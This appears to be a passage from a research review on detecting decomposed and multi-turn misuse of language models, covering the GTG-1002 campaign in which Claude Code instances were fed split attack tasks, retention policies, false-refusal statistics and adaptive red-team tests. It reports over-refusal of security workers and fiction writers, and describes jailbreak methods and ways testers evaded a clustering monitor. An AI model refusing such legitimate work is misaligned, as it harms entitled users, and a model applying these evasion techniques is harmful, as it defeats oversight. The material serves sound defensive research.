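Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a provider handled a split attack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

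The attackers used a program that divided the operation into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking stolen credentials and extracting data, and assigned them to many instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. The program kept track of the whole attack and combined the results, so no instance of Claude needed the full plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

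Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but does not explain how it linked the sessions. It cites the volume and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second, only as evidence that Claude was working largely without human direction. Anthropic may have compared evidence from separate sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe, but it does not report whether the accounts shared details such as payment information or network addresses.

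The time to detection is also unknown, because Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign. Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations.

Even a short delay matters because these attacks are fast. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, so an attacker could do both in a day. Investigators who start from stored conversations can limit a campaign, but they may be too late to protect its first victims.

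Afterward, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began to prototype systems for detecting autonomous attacks early and to develop new ways to investigate large distributed operations. The bans did not stop others from working the same way. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

### Looking for patterns without reading every chat

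No team can read millions of conversations, and most users would not want it to. A help article listed in Anthropic's *Consumers* presents the company's Clio tool as a way to analyze usage patterns while protecting users' data. A language model summarizes each conversation without identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts can read these descriptions instead of the chats.

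If many new accounts appear in one narrow group, they may belong to a coordinated operation, even if none of their chats breaks a rule. The group's description alone would be weak grounds for a ban, so investigators would need to read some of the conversations.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues consider regrouping all past transcripts too slow for live monitoring, so this kind of analysis suits later review better than blocking.

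The summaries can also omit the evidence that connects the parts of a split task. In the phishing case, the three requests might have only the target company's name in common, and a summary that protects privacy may leave that name out.

### How long providers keep conversations

A provider can connect a new request with an old one only if it has kept some record of the old one. The periods depend on the product and the user's settings. These were the terms in November 2026, except that the two periods for ordinary consumer chats come from AiNews, which described them when Anthropic introduced the choice:

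| Data | Retention period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default abuse monitoring logs | up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | no prompts or replies in those logs, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | at least 30 days by default |
| Consumer Claude chats, if the user allows training | five years |
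| Consumer Claude chats, if the user does not | 30 days |
| Claude chats flagged as violations | text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |

The last row applies to both Anthropic's consumer users and its business customers. Keeping flagged chats longer helps investigators when at least one part of a task looked suspicious. It doesn't help with a decomposition attack whose parts all passed as harmless, because those chats are deleted on the ordinary schedule.

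Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes Fable and Mythos as models with a higher risk of misuse. The 30-day retention minimum applies to them on every platform, including other companies' cloud services. Automated systems review the retained data by default. Anthropic logs any human access to it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

### The privacy objection

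Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode those agreements when it took effect in June 2026. The company argued that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it will miss the pattern. It also said it does not train on business customers' data without their explicit permission.

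According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers understood this reasoning but still could not accept the rule. Some work under strict regulations about who may read legal material, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's staff lack the clearance that these customers' own reviewers have. Companies may also have to notify all their customers and change contracts whenever another supplier stores their data.

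OpenAI replied to the same concern in August with OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which announced a system called Private Safety Processing. It works as follows:

1. The customer's conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related conversations.
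3. If they find any, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert but cannot read the conversations.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal against a decision.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced soon afterward, also let customers hold the data. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send their flags to the customer's security team. Anthropic's staff do not have to review the flags.

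The 30-day retention minimum was still the default in November, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal. Until the new safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention, for a limited time and only in their own internal applications. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers to that traffic.

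Both designs work well for a company whose employee misuses the model or loses a password, since the company wants to catch the culprit. They are much less effective when the customer is dishonest, because a front company for an attack would receive the alerts itself and learn which activity was flagged.

OpenAI can still act on an alert's category and severity, although these are weak evidence for closing an account. It has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers. It may notify the customer, keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read that content if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

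Separate storage may also make it harder to connect one customer's traffic with another's. These systems are for organizations. Consumers cannot keep the logs on a private server, so the privacy of ordinary chats depends mostly on retention periods and the provider's controls over its staff.

### Trusted access

A request to analyze malware may come from a criminal or from someone who defends a hospital's network. Trusted access programs collect information about the user in advance so the provider can allow work it would otherwise refuse.

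This changes the calculation in the section on timing, where a refusal is worthwhile if the probability of a harmful goal exceeds c/(c + m). Even when the request is identical, a successful identity check lowers that probability, and a refusal hurts a professional defender more than it hurts a casual user.

OpenAI's program for cybersecurity, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak. According to OpenAI, its levels at the end of November 2026 were:

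| Level | Who can apply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no application needed | ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | individuals and organizations | fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models |
| Daybreak Red | organizations only | fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialized cyber models |

Even Red keeps some safeguards, and GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. The reduced refusals are off by default, so approved users must turn them on for a request. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own authorized security work and may not build it into products for other people. Otherwise, people OpenAI has not vetted could use Daybreak through those products, which would undermine the identity check.

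Individual applicants must pass an identity check that includes a government ID. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and the passkey makes it harder to take over.

OpenAI's contract for trusted cybersecurity access holds organizations responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. It forbids sharing those credentials with third parties and requires organizations to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. These terms appeared in English in August 2026 on the Albanian version of the application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are not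 expected to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic restricts whole models in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Forrester lists approved biology researchers among the users of the model's predecessor, Mythos 5.

In biology, information about the applicant can matter as much as the request, as with the military institute in the chikungunya case. Identity checks can reveal such information.

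Trusted access does not exempt users from monitoring. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, and a project with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's Mythos models have the same default 30-day minimum retention period as Fable.

### When the attacker and the account do not match

A banned attacker may open another account with a clean record. Identity checks make this harder, but providers require the strictest checks only for restricted capabilities, which many parts of a split task may not need.

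A company may also send thousands of users' requests through a single API key, so suspicious requests under one account may come from unrelated people. Banning the account would cut off every user because of one attacker. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which leaves finding the attacker to a company that may have much less experience doing so.

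A thief can also use someone else's account. Anthropic describes attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters who stole AI access keys during their intrusions. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. This misuse is harder to detect when the account has a good history, because the provider has reason to trust the early requests. Closing the account stops the thief but also interrupts the victim's business.

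The provider may never see some of the evidence. An attacker can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to plan the work and combine the results, as in the simulated attacks by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. An attacker could also divide the work among several companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges in its espionage report that it can observe only the use of Claude.

Longer retention cannot fill this gap, because each company would still have only its own fragments. Providers would have to compare records with one another. That is fairly easy for a malicious web address or a known piece of malware, which identifies an attack wherever it appears. But a request to write a password-reset email is not enough to identify an attack, so companies would have to share large numbers of innocent customers' conversations to find the related requests.

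## False refusals, computing cost and delay

Conversation-level defenses refuse some legitimate requests, use computing power on every conversation and can delay answers. These drawbacks often determine which defense a provider can use and how strictly the provider can apply it.

### How errors per turn add up

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, and it flags a whole conversation if it flags any turn in it. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless 50-turn conversation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

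In practice, errors are rarely independent. They cluster around certain users and subjects, and they can also repeat within a conversation. A filter that reads the history processes the same alarming sentence again at every later turn, so if it misjudges the sentence once, it will probably do so again.

However the false flags are distributed, the average is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 per conversation. If the affected conversations contain m false flags each on average, the share of conversations affected is 0.05/m, which is 0.5% when m = 10. If the filter flags either every turn of a conversation or none, m is 50 and the share is 0.1%. Clustering therefore reduces the number of people affected, but those people are flagged repeatedly. Someone who analyzes malware for a living may have a false flag in most conversations, while most other users never have one.

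### When almost every conversation is harmless

Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate per conversation. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 10 conversations in a million are harmful, a detector with 90% recall finds 9 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of its flags are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to only 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, about 55 times lower.

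The harm from 500 false flags depends on what the provider does with them. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the review takes about 42 hours per million conversations. If each flag closes an account, the provider may ban 500 innocent users to remove 9 attackers.

### False alarms on ordinary chats

Sanjay Mishra and colleagues' *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* includes a test of its risk-accumulation detectors on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. The conversations had 2 to 16 user messages, and the researchers excluded any with unsafe keywords. The main text gives false-alarm rates between 0 and 20% for thresholds set on the original and paraphrased benchmarks. The paper's tables show a much wider range:

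| Detector | Data used to set the threshold | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | CoSafe attacks | 0.018 | 100% (of 120 chats) |
| Fixed weights | original benchmark | 0.994 | 0% |
| Fixed weights | paraphrased benchmark | 0.643 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | original benchmark | 0.994 | 0% (11.6% in the text) |
| CRA-Net | paraphrased benchmark | 0.643 | 20% |
| CRA-Net | five attack types | 0.509 | 80% |
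| CRA-Net DA | original benchmark | 0.667 | 60% (0% in the text) |
| CRA-Net DA | paraphrased benchmark | 0.697 | 0% |
| CRA-Net DA | five attack types | 0.476 | 100% |
| CRA-Net DA | the ShareGPT chats themselves | 0.492 | 0% |

A false-positive rate of zero can mean that the threshold is too high for almost anything to reach. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the fixed-weight detector's highest score on the 750 CoSafe attacks was 0.688. If scores are comparable between the two experiments, the detector would have missed all of these attacks at a threshold of 0.994. To catch 90% of them, the researchers had to lower the threshold to about 0.018, where the detector flagged every harmless chat in the sample.

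The false-positive rate depends just as much on which harmless conversations are tested. At the same threshold of 0.994, the fixed-weight detector flagged two-thirds of the benchmark's own harmless conversations, which cover subjects similar to the attacks. Its false-positive rate of zero on ShareGPT therefore doesn't show that it would avoid flagging people who discuss sensitive subjects for good reasons.

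Mishra and colleagues recommend the setting in the last row for production because CRA-Net DA also caught every attack in their test set at that setting. But they chose the threshold to keep false alarms low on these same chats, and did not check it on others. Raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the share of chats flagged from all to none, so a small shift in scores could undo the result. The reported recall also rises from 90% at the lower threshold to 100% at the higher one, which is impossible for one detector on one test set. The 90% may be the target from the validation data.

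Even if a sound test produces no false alarms in 1,000 chats, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a provider would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million conversations.

### Security workers and novelists

False-refusal rates averaged over ordinary chats don't show how often models refuse people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in which participants defended computer systems. The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for a model the paper describes as safety-focused, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open-source one.

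The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", but 11.2% of prompts with the same meaning that lacked them. Explicit authorization did not remove this difference. Attackers who expect a filter have a strong reason to avoid these words, but defenders can hardly do without them.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on false refusals of fiction writers. One of its tests uses 35 harmless role-playing prompts, such as a question to a mage about assassination by dream magic. Qwen2-VL fully or partly refused 57% of these prompts and DeepSeek-Coder 43%, while Llama 3.3 refused 9% and DeepSeek-R1 none. All four are older open models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

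One multi-turn test for false refusals has 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, including an invented world with magic and a university ethics course. The prompts are harmless within their scenario, though many would look harmful outside it. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the first five prompts but 56% of all 20, which implies about 51% for the last 15. Qwen2-VL's full compliance rates were just under 40% for the first five and 27% for all 20.

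Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to replies that drift from what the scenario calls for and then become context for later ones. Their setup suggests another cause. The model received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, its input was the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies, so it lacked the text that made the prompts harmless. A service that truncates long conversations can likewise remove a novelist's opening explanation of the plot.

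Clinicians face a similar risk, since a question about a lethal dose may come from a doctor or from someone who intends harm. None of these tests measures how often models refuse clinicians.

### Whether an explanation helps

A false refusal does less damage if the user can clear up the misunderstanding. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one example, a student in a social media marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns with 14 models. Some simulated users explained their purpose after the first reply, while others only objected, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see, okay."

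The researchers listed the harmless information that each user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many the model supplied:

| Situation | Needed information supplied (range over the 14 models) |
|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not explained | 10.5–37.6% |
| Single reply, purpose explained in the request | 25.2–72.1% |
| Whole conversation, purpose never explained | 15.3–49.6% |
| Whole conversation, purpose explained later | 37.0–75.2% |

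The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because a whole conversation gives the model several chances to supply each item. Every model supplied more information when the user explained the purpose. Turns in which the user gave a reason scored 16.4 percentage points above the model's average, while turns in which the user argued with a refusal scored 7.1 points below it.

The explanations also led to more harmful replies. The share of conversations containing at least one rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations offer more chances for a harmful reply, but the difference between the models is far too large for length to explain. A model's first refusal was also a poor predictor of its later behavior, since conversations that opened with a flat refusal ended about as harmful as the others.

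Zheng and colleagues knew that their users' purposes were harmless because they took those purposes from descriptions that people had checked. A provider has only the transcript. After a refusal, an honest user would give a reason and ask again, but an attacker can give the same reason, and the exchange resembles a multi-turn jailbreak. A defense that refuses everything after one flag, as THRD does, gives honest users no chance to explain.

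### Why published rates cannot be ranked

A single refusal rate can combine decisions by several systems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a classifier that stops the request, a refusal written by the model, and a filter on the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look harmful but are not, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would not remove the classifier's refusals, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

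Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Across all the prompts in that study, a search for typical refusal openings gave rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, a nearly fivefold difference. A judge that assessed the complete answers gave rates of 20.9% and 11.5%, a less than twofold difference. The results differ because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers anyway, while Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational way that the search misses.

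Published rates for different defenses vary even more in what they count:

| Defense or test | Rate | Unit | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's production classifiers | 0.05% | exchange | real traffic, including any misuse |
| Clustering monitor, at 100 harmless conversations to one | 1.47% | conversation | simulated work by coding and web agents |
| Zscaler's two-level classifier | 2.8% | conversation | mostly ordinary chats |
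| Models in the security competition | 12.2% | conversation | authorized defensive work |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | conversation | chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Opus 5 with its classifier | 23.6% | prompt | prompts chosen to look harmful |

These figures can't be used to rank the defenses by precision. They depend partly on the unit, since a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange could affect up to 1% of conversations with 20 exchanges. The choice of test conversations matters even more. At one threshold, the fixed-weight detector had rates of 0% and 67% on different material. A detector can also achieve a low false-positive rate by missing more attacks. To rank the defenses fairly, researchers would need to run them all on the same harmless and harmful conversations, count errors in the same unit and compare false positives at equal recall.

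### Reading a conversation once or forty times

False positives limit how strict a monitor can be, and computing cost limits how much it can read. Suppose a conversation has 40 turns of 500 tokens each, and a guard model rereads everything after every turn. It reads 500 tokens after the first turn, 1,000 after the second and 20,000 after the last. The total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 500 × (40 × 41)/2 = 410,000 tokens.

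If the guard stores its earlier work, it processes each token only once, for a total of 20,000 tokens. Doubling the conversation to 80 turns doubles this total to 40,000, but almost quadruples the number of tokens processed with rereading, to 1.62 million.

A cache stores the intermediate results that a model needs from earlier tokens when it processes new ones. The model must still compare new tokens with the old ones, so later turns take somewhat more computation than early ones. The cache is valid only while the earlier text stays the same, so if the service removes old turns or replaces them with a summary, the guard has to reprocess the changed text and everything after it.

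*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured a 938 MB cache for a guard model reading a reply of 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the 40-turn conversation would need about 1.9 GB, so a provider can't keep caches indefinitely for millions of open chats. When a user returns after the cache has expired, the guard must reread the history.

Running scores do not always avoid this extra computation. In principle, the framework of Mishra and colleagues only needs to update its score at each turn, but their implementation recomputes the signals from the start of the conversation. On an ordinary processor, this took 73 milliseconds per turn in an 8-turn conversation, 407 at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128 turns. CRA-Net itself took only 2.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, so nearly all the time went into preparing its input. A small version of Llama Guard 3 read a complete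 8-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so the running score saved almost no time at that length.

### Checking before, during or after the reply

If a service runs a check while the model prepares its reply, and holds back the first words until the check finishes, the user notices a delay only if the check takes longer than the preparation. The slowest methods take far longer, and THRD's full analysis adds 15 seconds or more per turn.

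A guard that checks the reply must wait for the model to write it. If the system withholds the text until the reply is complete, users lose the benefit of streaming (seeing the words as the model writes them). Checking at intervals during streaming avoids most of that delay, but each check must be fast.

Zhang and colleagues measured 8-billion-parameter guard models and found that delay and memory use grew in proportion to the length of the text, with delay reaching nearly 500 milliseconds at 10,000 tokens. Their alternative uses the protected model itself. At intervals, the service makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply and adds the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which the user never receives. A linear probe then reads the model's activations at that marker and stops the reply if they indicate harm.

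The marker is useful because safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse at the beginning of its turn. Adding the marker mid-reply seems to make the model assess the text so far as if it were about to begin a new answer. In tests on several model families, a probe at the marker was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data and consistently better than a probe at the last word written.

The probe reuses the model's cache, so each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB of memory regardless of length. A reply of 10,000 tokens needs 400 checks if they run every 25 tokens, the interval Zhang and colleagues used against attacks. Those checks take about 10 seconds in total with the probe, and about 100 seconds with a guard whose time per check rises steadily from near zero to 500 milliseconds. A guard that keeps its own cache, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, also avoids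 most of the repeated work.

On XSTest, with Gemma 2 9B as the protected model, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3%, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 8.6%. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, an ordinary knowledge test. A flag at any check during the reply counted as an error. These tests used only single questions, so they don't measure how often the probe would interrupt a long, harmless conversation.

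Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when a reply is checked as it streams, the user may receive a few harmful tokens before it stops. The service can prevent this by holding back the latest 25 tokens until the next check. At 50 tokens per second, that would delay the start of the reply by half a second.

Reviewing a conversation after it ends does not delay replies, so the provider can use a slow model or a human reviewer. This works better against long campaigns than against attacks that need only one answer.

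### What each way of saving may miss

Providers can reduce these costs in several ways, most of which give up some information:

| Method | What it saves | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | rereading earlier turns | nothing, as long as the cache exists and the text has not changed |
| Compression | tokens in the guard's input | the model's replies, exact wording or early turns, depending on what it removes |
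| Probe on the model's activations | running a separate model | harm that the activations do not reveal, or that differs from the probe's training data |
| Cascade | most uses of the expensive classifier | every attack that the first stage passes |
| Sampling | reading most conversations | every attack outside the sample |

Caching is the obvious first choice because it does not change what the guard reads, and it can save more computation than compression. Suppose each turn contains 500 tokens, 100 of them from the user. A guard that rereads all the user's messages after every turn processes 82,000 tokens over 40 turns, about four times the 20,000 processed by a guard that reads the complete conversation with a cache. Reading only the user's messages, with a cache, would reduce the total to 4,000.

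That further saving is risky because Kim did not test attackers who know about the compression, and the results were unstable. With the hyphenated list, Nemotron's recall ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Qwen3Guard's recall on the hyphenated list was 93.8% when Kim trained it on that layout alone, but 31.4% when Kim trained it on all three layouts together. A developer would have to test each trained guard instead of relying on the method's best result.

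A cascade most delays the users whose questions most often trigger its second check, and these are largely the same users who get the most false refusals.

Sampling gives the least protection per conversation. If a provider reviews a random 5% of conversations with a recall of 90%, it finds 4.5% of the harmful ones. But if an attacker has 30 conversations that are each recognizably harmful, the chance of finding at least one is about 75%.

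Random sampling of sessions is nearly useless against a split task. If the three requests in the phishing case arrive in separate sessions, a 5% sample has a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing all three. Selecting 5% of accounts and reading all their sessions takes the same amount of computation and raises the chance to 5%. If the attacker uses a separate account for each request, the chance falls back to 1 in 8,000.

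## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defense

Researchers often test a defense with attacks that predate it. A real attacker who gets a refusal can change the request, open another account or study how the defense works. The measured protection therefore depends heavily on how freely the attacker in the test can adapt.

### Recorded attacks, attacker agents and informed people

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of recorded conversations. Hu and colleagues tested their two-level classifier this way, and Kim did the same with compressed lists. Every defense receives the same input, so other researchers can easily repeat the comparison. But the user's messages in a recording respond to another model's replies. If the defended model answers the second message more cautiously, the recorded third message may no longer fit. The attack then fails, although a live attacker might have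 asked something else.

An attacker agent reads each of the model's replies before writing its next message, so it can react to a defense without knowing how the defense works. In the setting that *MT-JailBench* (2026) defines, the agent sees only the model's written replies, not its parameters, standing instructions or safety classifiers.

The most demanding test gives skilled people full details of the defense and enough time to look for weaknesses.

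Li and colleagues compared three versions of the X-Teaming attack with the same limits on turns and retries. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attacker | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows a fixed plan | 77 | 54 | 47 | 27 |
| adjusts its choices to feedback | 81 | 64 | 60 | 34 |
| uses agents that revise the plan | 98 | 82 | 70 | 47 |

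The average rose from 51% with the fixed plan to 74% with the agents. The three versions also differ in their planning resources, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase. The models had no added defenses, so the experiment does not show how much adaptation helps against a monitor.

Adaptation can also change which defense looks best. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares several ways to make a model safer while it runs. The defenses performed about equally against random variations of a single prompt. But against Crescendo and ActorAttack, two of the paper's own methods did much better than written safety instructions. They raised the share of attacks resisted by about 15 and 30 percentage points over the undefended model.

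### What people and automated attacks find

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human attackers could defeat the defenses of the time over several turns. Several later projects used the attacks from that study, called MHJ, as a test set. The attackers wrote those messages in response to the models and defenses of 2024, so a newer defense that stops the recorded messages might still fail against the same people if they adapted to it.

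People and automated methods also tend to find different weaknesses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural inputs that automated methods find with access to a model's internals. But people discovered some strategies, including multi-turn attacks, that automated methods had not produced and that transferred well between models. The paper also cites evidence that the most capable attacker models perform about as well as experienced human testers.

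In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human testers succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A case counted as a human success if anyone in the group succeeded, so the result does not show what one person could do. The paper recommends that AI companies give human testers details of every defense in the system.

### What a test has to report

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, avoids comparing published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different harmful goals, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

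These choices affect results even when the attack and the model have the same names. Li and colleagues found that the FITD attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 71% of cases, while Gong and colleagues found 24.1%. Gong and colleagues also tested X-Teaming against undefended GPT-4o. It succeeded in 73.0% of cases when the attacker's judge used a five-point scale and 51.6% when the judge used a four-point scale with different instructions. That 21-point difference is larger than the effect of many defenses.

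To make a result interpretable, researchers need to state:

- what the attacker knows, from the replies alone to the monitor's design, scores and thresholds;
- how many turns and attempts the attacker gets for each goal, and whether the conversation and the monitor's memory start afresh each time;
- whether the attacker can open new accounts, and what happens to accounts that the monitor flags;
- which judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and whether one harmful reply is enough or the attacker must complete the whole task;
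- whether the content would actually help the attacker;
- how much the monitor can read, which may be one turn, one session or several linked sessions.

Whether researchers reset the monitor is especially important in tests of defenses with memory, because clearing its records before every attempt removes the evidence it is supposed to accumulate.

The defense can also distort the evaluation. D-Judge rewrites replies to mislead an attacker's judge, so the same rewrites could mislead a judge that measures attack success. Gong and colleagues therefore score the protected model's original reply.

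A reply may sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. Evaluators can check this by comparing its detail with an unprotected model's answer, as Anthropic did in its red-team program. They can also use tasks with a verifiable solution that the attacker cannot find without the protected model.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

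P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who needs only one success would get it in 50 attempts on average, even though that rate may look excellent in a results table.

Attempts on the same goal may not be independent. Suppose every attempt succeeds for 2% of goals and no attempt succeeds for the other 98%. The success rate would still be 2% after 100 attempts. Real results usually lie between this case and full independence.

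If the measured success rate is q within m attempts, independence predicts 1 − (1 − q)^(n/m) within n attempts. The table applies this formula to TurnGate's live test and to the models trained in *TRACE*, which the researchers also tested against an automated attack that uses single prompts:

| Defense | Initial measurement | Later measurement | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
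| TurnGate | 26% after 1 round | just under 68% after 5 | 78% |
| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% within 3 attempts | 38.3% within 10 | 34% |
| TRACE, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% within 3 attempts | 16.7% within 10 | 18% |

The measured success rates are close to the predictions, so the rate after a few attempts would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. On Llama, the success rate more than tripled between the third attempt and the tenth.

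TRACE still made the attacker's work harder. Without TRACE, the attacker succeeded against the Llama model within three attempts on 67.5% of goals. The average number of attempts rose from 3.5 without TRACE to 8.0 with it. Goals the attacker never reached apparently count as ten attempts in this average, so the true increase is probably larger.

Rewording a refused request helps an attacker much less than changing approach. Li and colleagues retried refused requests with slightly different wording, which raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points on four models. FITD reached 44% to 96% on the same models in conversations of similar length. The number of attempts is therefore informative only if we also know how much the attacker may change between them.

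### Two months of attacks on the stateful monitor

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave their clustering monitor one of the most thorough adaptive tests of a defense that links accounts. Six people attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

The testers had full access to the safeguard. A dashboard showed them how suspicious the monitor rated each request, which cluster the request joined and whether the monitor would block it. They could run several sessions side by side, start new ones and clear the monitor's memory. This let them tell whether an attack failed because of the monitor or because the model itself refused.

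The targets were again public cybersecurity exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker attack models generally could not. The testers used four kinds of attack. They tried to mislead the monitor with false evidence, presented harmful work as ordinary programming, split the task within one conversation, and split it across sessions and accounts.

The test revealed two main weaknesses. Differences in wording could scatter related requests among neighboring clusters, which delayed the review of a split attack. Ambiguous requests could also remain in a cluster's memory for too long and cause many false positives. These false positives mainly hurt legitimate users, and counting only successful attacks would have missed them.

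Because of these weaknesses, the final design lets a request count toward several neighboring clusters, which counters the scattering. It also ranks the records in each cluster and drops duplicates, which reduces false positives.

Brown and colleagues report session counts for two of the four families:

| Attack family | Sessions caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| false evidence aimed at the monitor | 528 of 644 | 82% |
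| task split within one conversation | 29 of 29 | 100% |

A 100% detection rate on only 29 sessions is compatible with a true rate as low as about 88%, even if the sessions were independent. The two families together account for 673 sessions, less than a quarter of the total. There is no such count for attacks split across accounts, which the monitor was built to catch. The monitor also changed during the test, and the counts do not separate its versions.

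The six testers were among the paper's authors, so they probably understood the monitor better than outsiders would have, but they were less independent. They concluded that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the tasks, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Why repetition helps a monitor with memory

A monitor that forgets each conversation gives a persistent attacker a fresh chance every time. One that remembers can use failed attempts as evidence.

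Suppose each attempt has probability p of succeeding and probability d of exposing the attacker, after which the provider blocks all further attempts. If only one of these can happen in a given attempt, the chance that the attacker succeeds before exposure is

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p / (p + d).

With p = 0.02 and d = 0.10, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being exposed is at most about 17%, however many attempts they are prepared to make. Without the risk of exposure, 100 attempts would give them an 87% chance. If evidence accumulates, d rises with each attempt, which lowers the attacker's chance further.

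This calculation assumes that blocking works, but it may not if the attacker can open a new account after every ban. Brown and colleagues' monitor groups requests by content, so the earlier evidence can still count after the attacker switches IDs.

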